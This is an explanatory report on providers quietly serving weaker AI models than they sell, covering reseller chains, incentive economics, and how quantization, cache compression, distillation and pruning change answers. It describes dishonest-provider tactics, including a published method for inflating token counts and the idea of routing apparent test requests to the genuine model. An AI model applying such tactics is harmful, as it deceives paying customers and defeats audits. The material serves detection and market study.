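# Quiet degradation of served AI models: commercial incentives, detection and market checks

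## How AI models are served, sold and resold

Quiet degradation is an undisclosed change to an AI service that makes it worse than what the provider sold. These services run language models, which are programs that answer written requests with text, computer code or instructions to other software. Most users pay a company to run the model and send it requests over the internet. The company can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a version of the same model that costs less to run. Buyers see only the text and can rarely tell, partly because a model may give different answers to the same question even when the provider is honest.

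### From request to answer

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and then leaves fixed. Running the model means using those numbers to do arithmetic on an input. A request contains the model's name, the user's text and perhaps a few settings. It goes to an endpoint, an address where one provider offers one named model. A router picks a machine to handle the request, and classifiers may screen the text for dangerous uses. In a chat product, the provider also puts a system prompt, standing instructions on tone and conduct, before the user's text.

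The machine then cuts the text into tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that each pass through the weights yields a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass with the longer text as input. This repeats until the answer is complete, so longer answers take more time and cost more to produce.

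The selection is usually a weighted lottery, and this step is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how even the lottery is. If token *i* has raw score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. They add up to 19.13, so the first action has a probability of 12.18/19.13, or 0.637. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that two identical requests draw different tokens, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

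| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request | Two requests differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

That is the spread for a single token. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference affects the rest of the text.

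A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because of traffic on the server. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round off when they add, so that order slightly affects the result. When the researchers fixed the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate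 speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

So a buyer cannot catch a dishonest provider by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers. Providers return little besides the text. Some also return the log probabilities of tokens, which carry far more information about the model than the text does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned at least one log probability per token, while four, including Anthropic, returned none.

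### The chain of sellers

The company that trains a model is its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their own models directly and through large cloud companies. OpenAI's models, for instance, have been on sale through Amazon's Bedrock since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company that runs these open-weight models for paying customers is called a host. Several hosts often sell the same model under the same name, though not always in the same form. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* notes that hosts may offer open-weight models at various levels of quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, and that the compressed versions may do worse on certain prompts.

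OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers and tells the customer which ones it uses. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, by default it first prioritises providers without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then chooses randomly among the cheapest of these, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. Customers can instead name the providers they want, refuse others, or accept only certain levels of quantization. Those who keep the defaults may have their requests answered by providers that ignore some of the settings they sent. One provider may also run two endpoints for the same model. DeepInfra, for example, has offered DeepSeek R1 through a standard endpoint and a "turbo" one.

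Resellers at the far end of the chain sell access to another company's model without documenting where requests go. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call them "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another). Customers use them for lower prices, for easier payment, or because the developer does not sell in their country. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these resellers from documented channels by practical signs. The reseller uses its own account with the model's supplier, so the customer has no relationship with that supplier. The reseller is typically an individual rather than a registered company, and often publishes no terms of service.

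All four kinds of company count as providers here because they answer requests with an AI model for payment. A buyer at the end of a long chain depends on every company in it. An honest gateway can pass on the output of a host that has degraded the model, and an honest reseller could do the same without knowing it.

### Two ways of charging

Programmers and businesses mostly pay per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model of that name at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token request with a 1,000-token answer costs two cents for the input and five cents for the output. The seller counts the tokens, and the count is not evidence of which model produced them.

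Chat products for the general public mostly charge a flat subscription fee and limit use instead of billing for the amount used. Providers differ in what they do when a subscriber reaches the limit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that from March 2026 ChatGPT moved paying subscribers from GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini once they had used up their allowance. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the manual page for its coding tool Claude Code, explains that use of the company's most capable models can draw on credits paid for separately from the subscription, depending on the plan.

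### What counts as quiet degradation

Many providers sell worse service openly. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, its Haiku 5.5 model starts at $0.10 per million input tokens, while its Fable 5.2 model costs $8, up to eighty times as much. A buyer who picks Haiku knows it is the weaker model. If Anthropic served Haiku under the name of Fable, that would be quiet degradation. Providers also charge openly for speed. OpenAI charges half the normal rate for its Batch and Flex options and double for its Fast mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same doubling for faster answers from that model, to $16 and $80 per million tokens. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5.4 mini at the usage limit is not quiet degradation either, because the company announced it. How prominent such a notice has to be is debatable. A line in release notes is a form of disclosure, but most subscribers will never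 see it.

Most bugs don't count as quiet degradation either, because they are obvious (the request fails or the text comes out garbled) or because the provider announces them. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images and said some users might see better results. But when a hidden fault lowers quality, customers get less than they paid for until the provider tells them, and it makes little difference to them that nobody intended it. Such a fault therefore counts as accidental quiet degradation.

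A user's impression that a model has got worse is sometimes right, but it is weak evidence that the service has changed. A model's answers vary randomly, and the user has seen only a few of them, on questions that change from day to day, so a run of poor answers may be due to chance. The user may also have become more demanding with practice.

Three distinctions help in sorting the cases. One concerns how many requests a change touches. Substitution means serving a different model from the one sold on every request; dilution means doing so on only a fraction of them. Cai and colleagues write the diluted service as a mixture,

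*P*(mixed) = *p* · *P*(sold) + (1 − *p*) · *P*(substitute),

where each *P* is a probability distribution over possible answers to a request and *p* is the share of requests that the genuine model answers. Substitution is the case *p* = 0. As *p* rises towards 1 the saving shrinks, and so does the trace that the substitute leaves in the answers. A provider could also vary *p*, and send the genuine model whatever looks like a test.

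A provider can degrade a service by changing the model or its settings. A smaller model, a quantized copy, a retrained variant and a model from another developer all have different weights from the model the buyer paid for. But a provider can also keep the weights and change settings such as the system prompt, the sampling rules or the reasoning effort, which is the budget of intermediate text that a model may produce before its answer. A test that confirms the weights would not detect degradation caused by these settings.

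The remaining distinction is between deliberate and accidental changes. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened the "Standard" thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that users preferred faster answers. The same update also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4. A subscriber could not have told the intended cut from the unintended one. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under heavy traffic might also send requests to a less busy variant of the model without intending to cheat. Outside evidence seldom establishes intent. Zhang and colleagues hold that a gap in quality or speed shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but does not establish the cause or identify the model behind it. Even when an endpoint's answers match the known pattern of another model, they treat the match as support rather than proof,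 and draw no conclusion about the operator's intent.

### Why a model name is a weak specification

Buyers can judge a model "worse than what the provider sold" only if they and the provider agree on what that was. Usually they have agreed only on a name, and a name can cover several releases at once. In Claude Code, "opus" selects Opus 5.5 when the customer connects to Anthropic directly and the older Opus 4.6 through Microsoft's Foundry platform. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI switched it to a new version at least four times between May and August 2026. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each new release and promises two weeks' notice by email.

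A model can also change when its name doesn't include "latest." In May 2026 OpenAI revised the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for programmers, and kept the name. In January it had rewritten the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort under one name, and a host may serve an open-weight model at any of several precisions. Changes to how a model is served need not make it worse. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 percent faster for programmers on the same weights.

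Developers offer fixed versions, or snapshots, as a partial remedy. OpenAI describes them as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Google is less definite, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic makes the most explicit promise in *Model IDs and versioning*. It undertakes not to update the weights or configuration behind a full model ID, and to release any new version under a new ID. Anthropic adds on the same page that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change over time, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour.

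Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose answers follow the same probability distribution as those of the model it advertises, for every kind of request a user might send. Checking a provider against this definition requires a reference model, either a trusted copy or an official endpoint, and someone has to choose its precision, system prompt and effort level. For an open-weight model, an auditor can download the weights and make those choices in public. The buyer of a closed model can compare only against the developer's own endpoint, which is good enough for checking a reseller but little use when the developer is the one under suspicion.

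## Why serving less than was sold can pay

A buyer who cannot compare a service with a trusted copy has to rely on the provider's reasons for being honest. Economists developed most of the relevant theory decades ago for used cars, repairs and medicine, and it fits AI services well.

### Hidden action by one seller

Moral hazard is the incentive to cut effort when the buyer pays in advance and cannot observe that effort. An AI provider chooses the model, its precision and the length of its reasoning after the customer has accepted the price, and the customer cannot see these choices. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, treat the customer as a principal who delegates a task to an agent, the provider. They point out that in most contract theory the principal writes the contract and can design it to keep the agent honest. But in AI services the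 provider sets the pricing scheme, and the customer has little leverage over it.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add that in the usual theory, the agent chooses only how hard to work. An AI provider chooses the model as well as the effort, which it sets through a token budget. So a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the provider ran a weaker model, cut the reasoning short, or delivered what the customer paid for and the model made a mistake.

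A monopolist has the same incentive as a small host with fifty rivals to serve less than it sold, if its customers cannot see what it runs.

### When honest sellers leave

Competition adds a separate problem, which Akerlof (1970) described in *The Market for "Lemons"* using second-hand cars. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price, *p*. Only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes lost legitimate business as well as the money cheats take from customers.

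Honest hosts face a pressure similar to that on honest car sellers, although a host chooses its quality while a car's is fixed before the sale. Suppose two hosts serve the same open-weight model, and running it properly costs an invented $6 per million tokens. The second host secretly answers a fifth of requests with a variant that costs $3.50, which lowers its average cost to $5.50. If both price at cost, OpenRouter's inverse-square weighting would give the second host about 54% of the traffic. If it used the cheaper variant for every request and charged $3.50, it would get about 75%. The honest host must then lose customers, sell at a loss or start cheating.

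Customers may also blame the wrong company. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that when buyers can't identify which firm made a product, poor quality from one firm reduces future sales for the whole industry. If one host's fault causes an open-weight model to give bad answers, a user may well blame the developer or give up on open-weight models altogether.

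The market for AI services as a whole has not collapsed like the used-car market in Akerlof's model. The risk is greatest where many sellers offer a model under the same name and buyers choose mostly on price, as happens with hosts and resellers.

### Answers that buyers cannot judge

Buyers can judge shoes before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it, but they can't judge some services even afterwards. Darby and Karni named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the theory, separates three ways an expert can exploit a customer. Undertreatment is a cheap fix for a fault that needs an expensive one, overtreatment is an expensive repair where a cheap one would do, and overcharging is billing for work never done.

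All of these have counterparts in AI services. A provider undertreats when it gives a hard question to a small model or allows too little reasoning. It overtreats when it bills by the token and lets a model reason at length about something trivial. It overcharges when it bills for a large model but runs a small one. If the question needed the large model, the provider has also undertreated the customer.

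Whether an AI answer is a credence good depends on the task. A programmer can run code and see if it works, but someone who asks for a summary of a long contract because they have no time to read it may never learn what the summary left out. If the code fails, even the programmer doesn't know whether the model named on the bill would have failed too, and users face the same uncertainty in nearly every task.

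Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that customers can verify what the expert did, for example by asking a mechanic for the replaced parts, or that the expert is liable when a cheap treatment proves inadequate. Buyers of AI text usually have neither protection. But in Chiu and Karni's model in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), where customers can't assess the service before or after buying it, a competitive market has no fraud-free equilibrium.

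### When honesty pays

Let *S* be what a provider saves in a month by diluting its service, *d* the chance that customers find out that month, and *V* the future profit it loses if they do. A month of dilution brings in *S* for certain and costs *d* × *V* on average. A provider that cares only about money therefore stays honest if

*S* < *d* × *V*.

If profits are steady, the same condition applies to a provider that plans to cheat every month, because it faces the same gamble each month.

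In this example with invented numbers, a host charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 per million to run, and a cheaper variant costs $3.50. The host sells 100,000 million tokens a month and sends 20% of them to the variant. It saves $2.50 per million on 20,000 million tokens, or $50,000 a month, on top of an honest profit of $400,000. If exposure would cost the host a year's profit, $4.8 million, a detection chance of about 1% a month is enough to deter it. If exposure would cost only three months' profit, the chance needs to be about 4%. The table varies the assumptions.

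| Invented case | Monthly saving | Profit at stake | Detection chance that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% diluted, 12 months at stake | $50,000 | $4.8 million | 1.0% a month |
| 20% diluted, 3 months at stake | $50,000 | $1.2 million | 4.2% |
| Every request substituted, 12 months | $250,000 | $4.8 million | 5.2% |
| Price only $6.50, 20% diluted, 12 months | $50,000 | $600,000 | 8.3% |
| Price only $6.50, 20% diluted, 3 months | $50,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
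| Both models cost a quarter as much, price still $10, 20% diluted, 12 months | $12,500 | $10.2 million | 0.1% |

Whether serving less than was sold pays depends on how the saving per token compares with the profit margin per token, and on how many months of that margin the provider expects to lose. The volume of sales doesn't matter, since it multiplies the saving and the profit equally. A host that charges barely more than its costs is much harder to deter because it has little profit to lose.

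Detection here means that customers find out and leave. If half of them would stay anyway, the required chance of their finding out doubles. A fine or a refund would lower it by adding to the amount at stake. A 1% monthly chance is probably easy to reach for a provider with many technically skilled customers, but less obviously so for a reseller whose customers came for the low price and never run a test.

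### How the pricing scheme steers the cheat

Per-token billing rewards a provider for running a cheaper model, since its costs fall while the bill stays the same. It also rewards overstating the number of tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues studied a way to do this without changing the text. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same word into tokens. If the model produced "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge double.

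Random splitting like this costs the provider nothing, but it looks suspicious if the provider has to publish each token's probability, because the model would almost never have produced such fragments. Many providers restrict sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95, and a customer could contest any reported token outside that set. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always works, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. Their algorithm splits a few tokens, favouring those with high numbers in the vocabulary, which tend to be long, and runs the result through the model once. It reports the longer version if every token passes, and the true one otherwise.

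In a test on answers to 600 real user prompts, a provider using Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model could overcharge by up to 11.2% at a threshold of 0.99, by 1.8% at 0.95 and by 0.28% at 0.90. At 0.99, the gain was still above 10.5% after subtracting the cost of the extra computation. The method worked at temperatures above 1, which suit creative writing more than most business uses, so 11.2% is closer to the maximum for this algorithm than to a typical figure. Providers that publish no probabilities are not subject to this check.

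Inflating token counts can also make a dishonest provider seem cheaper than its rivals. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a provider that advertises half its rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens. It earns the same from each answer and wins the customers who compare advertised prices. They show that, if every character must have the same price, only charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. Charging this way would not stop a provider from making the model wordier or serving a cheaper one. It also wouldn't help much with hidden reasoning, because customers cannot count characters in text they never see.

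Token billing should discourage providers from cutting a model's reasoning short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit for gateways that swap models, and excludes changes in reasoning effort because they bring a gateway no extra profit under token billing. In the simplest case this is right, and cutting reasoning even lowers profit. At the invented price of $10 and cost of $6 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of reasoning earn the provider 4 cents, while 4,000 tokens earn 1.6 cents. A provider paid this way has an incentive to let the model reason for too long, and Sreenivas and Larson list needless "overthinking" among the results of paying by the token.

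But the argument assumes that the provider counts tokens honestly. A provider that produces 4,000 hidden tokens and bills for 10,000 makes 7.6 cents, nearly twice the honest profit. Sun and colleagues, whose work Artola Velasco and colleagues cite, built an audit for tokens added to hidden reasoning. The argument also fails for a provider that sells below cost to gain customers, since every token it doesn't produce reduces its loss, and for a reseller that pays its supplier by the token but charges its customers a flat fee. So the exclusion in IRIS is reasonable for a gateway that counts honestly and profits on each token, but an auditor can't assume that a suspect does either.

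Flat subscriptions reverse the incentive, because revenue is fixed and every token adds to the provider's costs. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses 1.5 million tokens that cost the provider $6 per million. Shortening the answers by a third raises the monthly profit on that subscriber from $11 to $14. Those costs are invented, but ChatGPT's Plus plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023, and consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

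The first cuts to a model's token limit may also be hard to notice. Sreenivas and Larson fitted curves to the accuracy of several small models at different token limits. Their curve for Google's Gemma 4 E4B on a set of mathematics problems implies about 59% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, 81% at 2,000 and 85% at 4,000. Lowering the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 would reduce accuracy by about four percentage points, which a single user would be unlikely to detect. OpenAI said it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time because users preferred faster answers. That may well be true, but a provider that charges a flat fee has reason to make the same cut even when users don't prefer faster answers.

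### What holds providers back

Most businesses whose customers can't easily check quality don't cheat them all the time, and the usual explanation is reputation. Klein and Leffler worked out when reputation is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces quality, but that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it and leave. Even then, a firm stays honest only if the profit it expects from future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. This requires a price far enough above the costs the firm could avoid by leaving the business. If the price only just covers the cost of good quality, firms always cheat, so buyers who foresee this refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality.

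A price premium therefore works something like a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating. A firm can't resell its brand if it closes, so spending on one signals that it has something to lose. An AI host that sells near cost thus offers buyers the best price but the weakest assurance against cheating. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat cannot return under a new name, but an individual reselling access through an anonymous website can do so within a day.

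Easy switching deters degradation less than one might expect. A customer who suspects a provider can often move to another the same afternoon, so punishment is quick. But customers may also leave for other reasons, which means the provider has fewer months of profit at stake. Kahn (2026) describes Anthropic in this position in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, a report on the filing for the company's planned share sale. Anthropic has committed to enormous purchases of computing power, while its customers can leave at any time.

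Falling serving costs make cheating less attractive if prices don't fall with them, because a provider that cheats saves less and has more to lose, as the last row of the table shows. If costs and prices fall in proportion, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating does not change. OpenAI's recent figures show a bit of both. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article on the financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI spent $3.5 billion, mainly on running models, to bring in $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That is a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier and close to the 40% in the invented example. However, 张 puts the margin for the whole of 2025 at 42% and reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 20% and 80% in July 2026.

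Large developers have the most to lose from exposure. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) takes its margin figure from the same share-sale filing. Companies differ in what they count as a cost, so the figure may not be comparable with OpenAI's 39%, but a margin near 85% would put Anthropic close to the last row of the table. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the filing also shows positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large needs to keep its customers for years.

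Scarce computing power, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to dilute. Demand for computing power is growing. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has ordered, and OpenAI raised its planned spending from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). When a provider's machines are full, diluting the service frees capacity to sell to other customers. In the invented example, the $50,000 of machine time saved each month could serve another 8,300 million tokens at full quality, worth about $83,000 in sales. If demand dropped and machines stood idle, the same dilution would save little more than electricity. The temptation should therefore be strongest at busy hours and after popular launches, when a provider may also have an overloaded system as an innocent excuse.

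Artola Velasco and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough to prevent cheating. They point to carmakers that falsified emissions data and banks that manipulated markets, all large, regulated firms with reputations to protect. These cases show that such firms can cheat, but not how common cheating is among AI companies. The researchers' stronger argument is that a growing share of AI providers are small firms with little reputation to lose.

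## How providers cut the cost of serving, and what each cut does to answers

The invented host saved $2.50 per million tokens by running an unspecified "cheaper variant". *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which computation produced an answer, lists the likely ways a real provider that holds the full weights could make one. The provider can run a smaller model, store numbers with fewer bits, leave out parts of the network, drop earlier parts of the conversation, change the hidden prompt, cut the reasoning short, or take shortcuts in generating and reusing text. Providers also do most of these things openly, and some of them do the customer almost no harm.

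### Fewer bits per weight

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each. At that size, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB of memory, compared with 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB, plus a little for bookkeeping, at 4 bits. NVIDIA's A100, a common data-centre processor, has up to 80 GB, so the 16-bit model needs two, while the 4-bit model fits on one with room to spare.

The saving in time is just as important. To produce a token, the machine has to read all the weights from memory, and an A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second. Two A100s reading 70 GB each need 35 milliseconds per pass, while one A100 reading 35 GB needs 17.5 milliseconds, half the time on half the hardware. Batching spreads each pass over many users, but the comparison stays roughly the same until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing AI Inference Across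 the Deployment Stack* that if the chip has no circuits for low-precision arithmetic, the software converts the numbers back to 16 bits, and the only saving comes from the smaller memory footprint.

Quantization works by rounding. Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose a group of weights all lie between −0.7 and 0.7. Steps of 0.1 cover that range, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Now suppose one weight in the group is 7.0. The steps have to grow to 1.0 to reach it, so 0.234 becomes 0, as does every other weight between −0.5 and 0.5, which can be most of the group.

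Quantizing a model well therefore depends largely on limiting the effect of outliers. Engineers give each small group of weights its own step size and keep sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a 4-bit release that uses groups of 64 weights and keeps several parts at 8 or 16 bits.

At 8 bits, the loss is usually too small to notice. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five Llama and Qwen models with their quantized copies on 9,700 examples involving long inputs or long answers. Two 8-bit methods lost less than one percentage point on average, and three 4-bit methods lost between 1.8 and 6.9. The table also includes newer results from *K2-Horizon*, from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), and from *Hidden Language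 Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which compared three 4-bit methods on one model.

| Study | Model | Test | Points lost at 8 bits | Points lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mekala and colleagues | Five Llama and Qwen models | Long inputs and answers | 0.2–0.8 | 1.8–6.9 |
| *K2-Horizon* | 375 billion weights | Short benchmarks | At most 0.7 on any test | 0.6 |
| *K2-Horizon* | 32 billion weights | Short benchmarks | None | 1.1 |
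| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | – | 3.8 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | – | 1.3 |
| *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Multilingual reasoning | – | 0.8–3.4 |

The 4-bit results depend heavily on the model, the method and the task. Under one popular method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long multilingual documents, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. The small losses for K2-Horizon come from short tests, which its developers note do not establish accuracy at the full context length. Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit losses grew with input length and were worse outside English. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a study of small models, quantization lowered scores by about 7.5 points in chemistry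 and physics and 5.6 in mathematics. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) offers a plausible reason for such losses, that small errors build up as reasoning models write at length.

A host can serve a model at low precision without cheating. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, use a 4-bit format natively, so a host that serves them that way is serving the original. When a host secretly quantizes a model, the buyer sees the same style and price, and perhaps faster answers. Sometimes the answers also become more evasive. When asked for biographies, the 16-bit Llama-3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers, and the worst 4-bit copy gave none in 52%.

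### Compressing the stored conversation

A model doesn't reread the whole conversation for every new token. It stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, and looks them up when it needs them. This store is the KV cache. AWS Neuron's *KV Cache Quantization* gives its size as

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Llama's 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A single user with a long document can therefore take up nearly as much memory as the model itself at 4 bits. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves this, so the provider can serve twice as many such users on the same machine.

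*A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques, tested cache compression in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. An 8-bit cache reduced accuracy almost not at all. A 4-bit version typically lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, and 3-bit versions lowered them by up to 20 points on hard mathematics and programming. The 3-bit and 4-bit versions also slowed serving because the machine had to unpack the numbers before using them, so they are attractive mainly when memory runs out. In a simulated rush of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, the slowest 1% of users waited about 17 seconds for a first token with the 16-bit cache and 1.3 seconds with the 8-bit one. A provider under such load has a strong reason to compress, and its customers may well prefer the result.

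Quantizing the KV cache does severe damage at the lowest precision. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-8B retrieved information from long inputs. The model scored 84.2% with a 16-bit cache, 84.0% at 8 bits, 83.7% at 4, 81.4% at 2 and 47.8% at 1. The paper attributes most of the drop at 1 bit to rounding errors that reorder candidate tokens with nearly equal scores. For example, errors of −0.04 and +0.03 turn scores of 2.50 and 2.45 into 2.46 and 2.48, so the wrong token ranks first. When the researchers kept the original scores but assigned them to tokens in the order produced by the 1-bit cache, accuracy fell by 31.8 points, most of the full 36.4-point loss.

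Errors in the cache also compound, because the model computes each new key and value from a cache that already contains errors. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with long answers. With one 2-bit method, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 61% to 40% on competition mathematics, and its answers grew about 19% longer. With another 2-bit method, Phi-4 fell from 89% to 75% on a programming test and used 63% more tokens. Buyers can see the extra length, and they pay for it if they are billed by the token. The paper's own 2-bit method scored 60% on the mathematics test, so the choice of method can matter more than the amount of compression.

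Cache compression has also gone wrong by accident. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reports that on one generation of NVIDIA chips the 8-bit option lost precision when adding up very long lists of numbers. Accuracy at finding one fact in 128,000 tokens of text dropped from 91% to 13%, and a fix brought it back to 89%. Before the fix, an honest host could have turned on this standard option and missed the problem by running only a few short tests.

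### Smaller models and missing parts

The simplest way to cut serving costs is to run a smaller model. This may be a distilled model, or "student", trained to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". A good student can match its teacher on commonly reported tests. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this is weak evidence of equivalence, since training pushes the student to match only what the developer measures. A student may score as well as its teacher but be worse at recognizing when it is unsure, handling unusual inputs, or judging when to decline. Wang cites a test of distilled coding models that changed inputs in ways that should not have affected the answer, and found discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that accuracy scores had missed.

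Rare facts are the hardest thing to keep when a provider switches to a smaller model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer weights, from facts that can't be worked out and so have to be stored. Earlier research estimates that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. An institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, even if the model can already narrow it down to the last five centuries. Li tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Size accounted for about 91% of the variation in score, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On popular benchmarks, by contrast, a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. So a provider could replace a large model with a recent small one, and most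 customers would notice little until they asked about something obscure.

Pruning removes parts of a trained model instead. Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time on ordinary hardware, which multiplies by the zeros anyway, so providers gain more from removing whole blocks. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), Wen, Sun and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Among questions the original model got right both in writing and by picking from a list, the pruned model could pick the right answer but not write it in 12% of English cases, 39% of Swahili ones and 50% of Bengali ones. In those cases the first token of the correct answer had typically slipped to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The scoring is a little harsh in places.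 In one example, the original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "around 1427" and the pruned one to "the 15th century", which is vaguer but not false.

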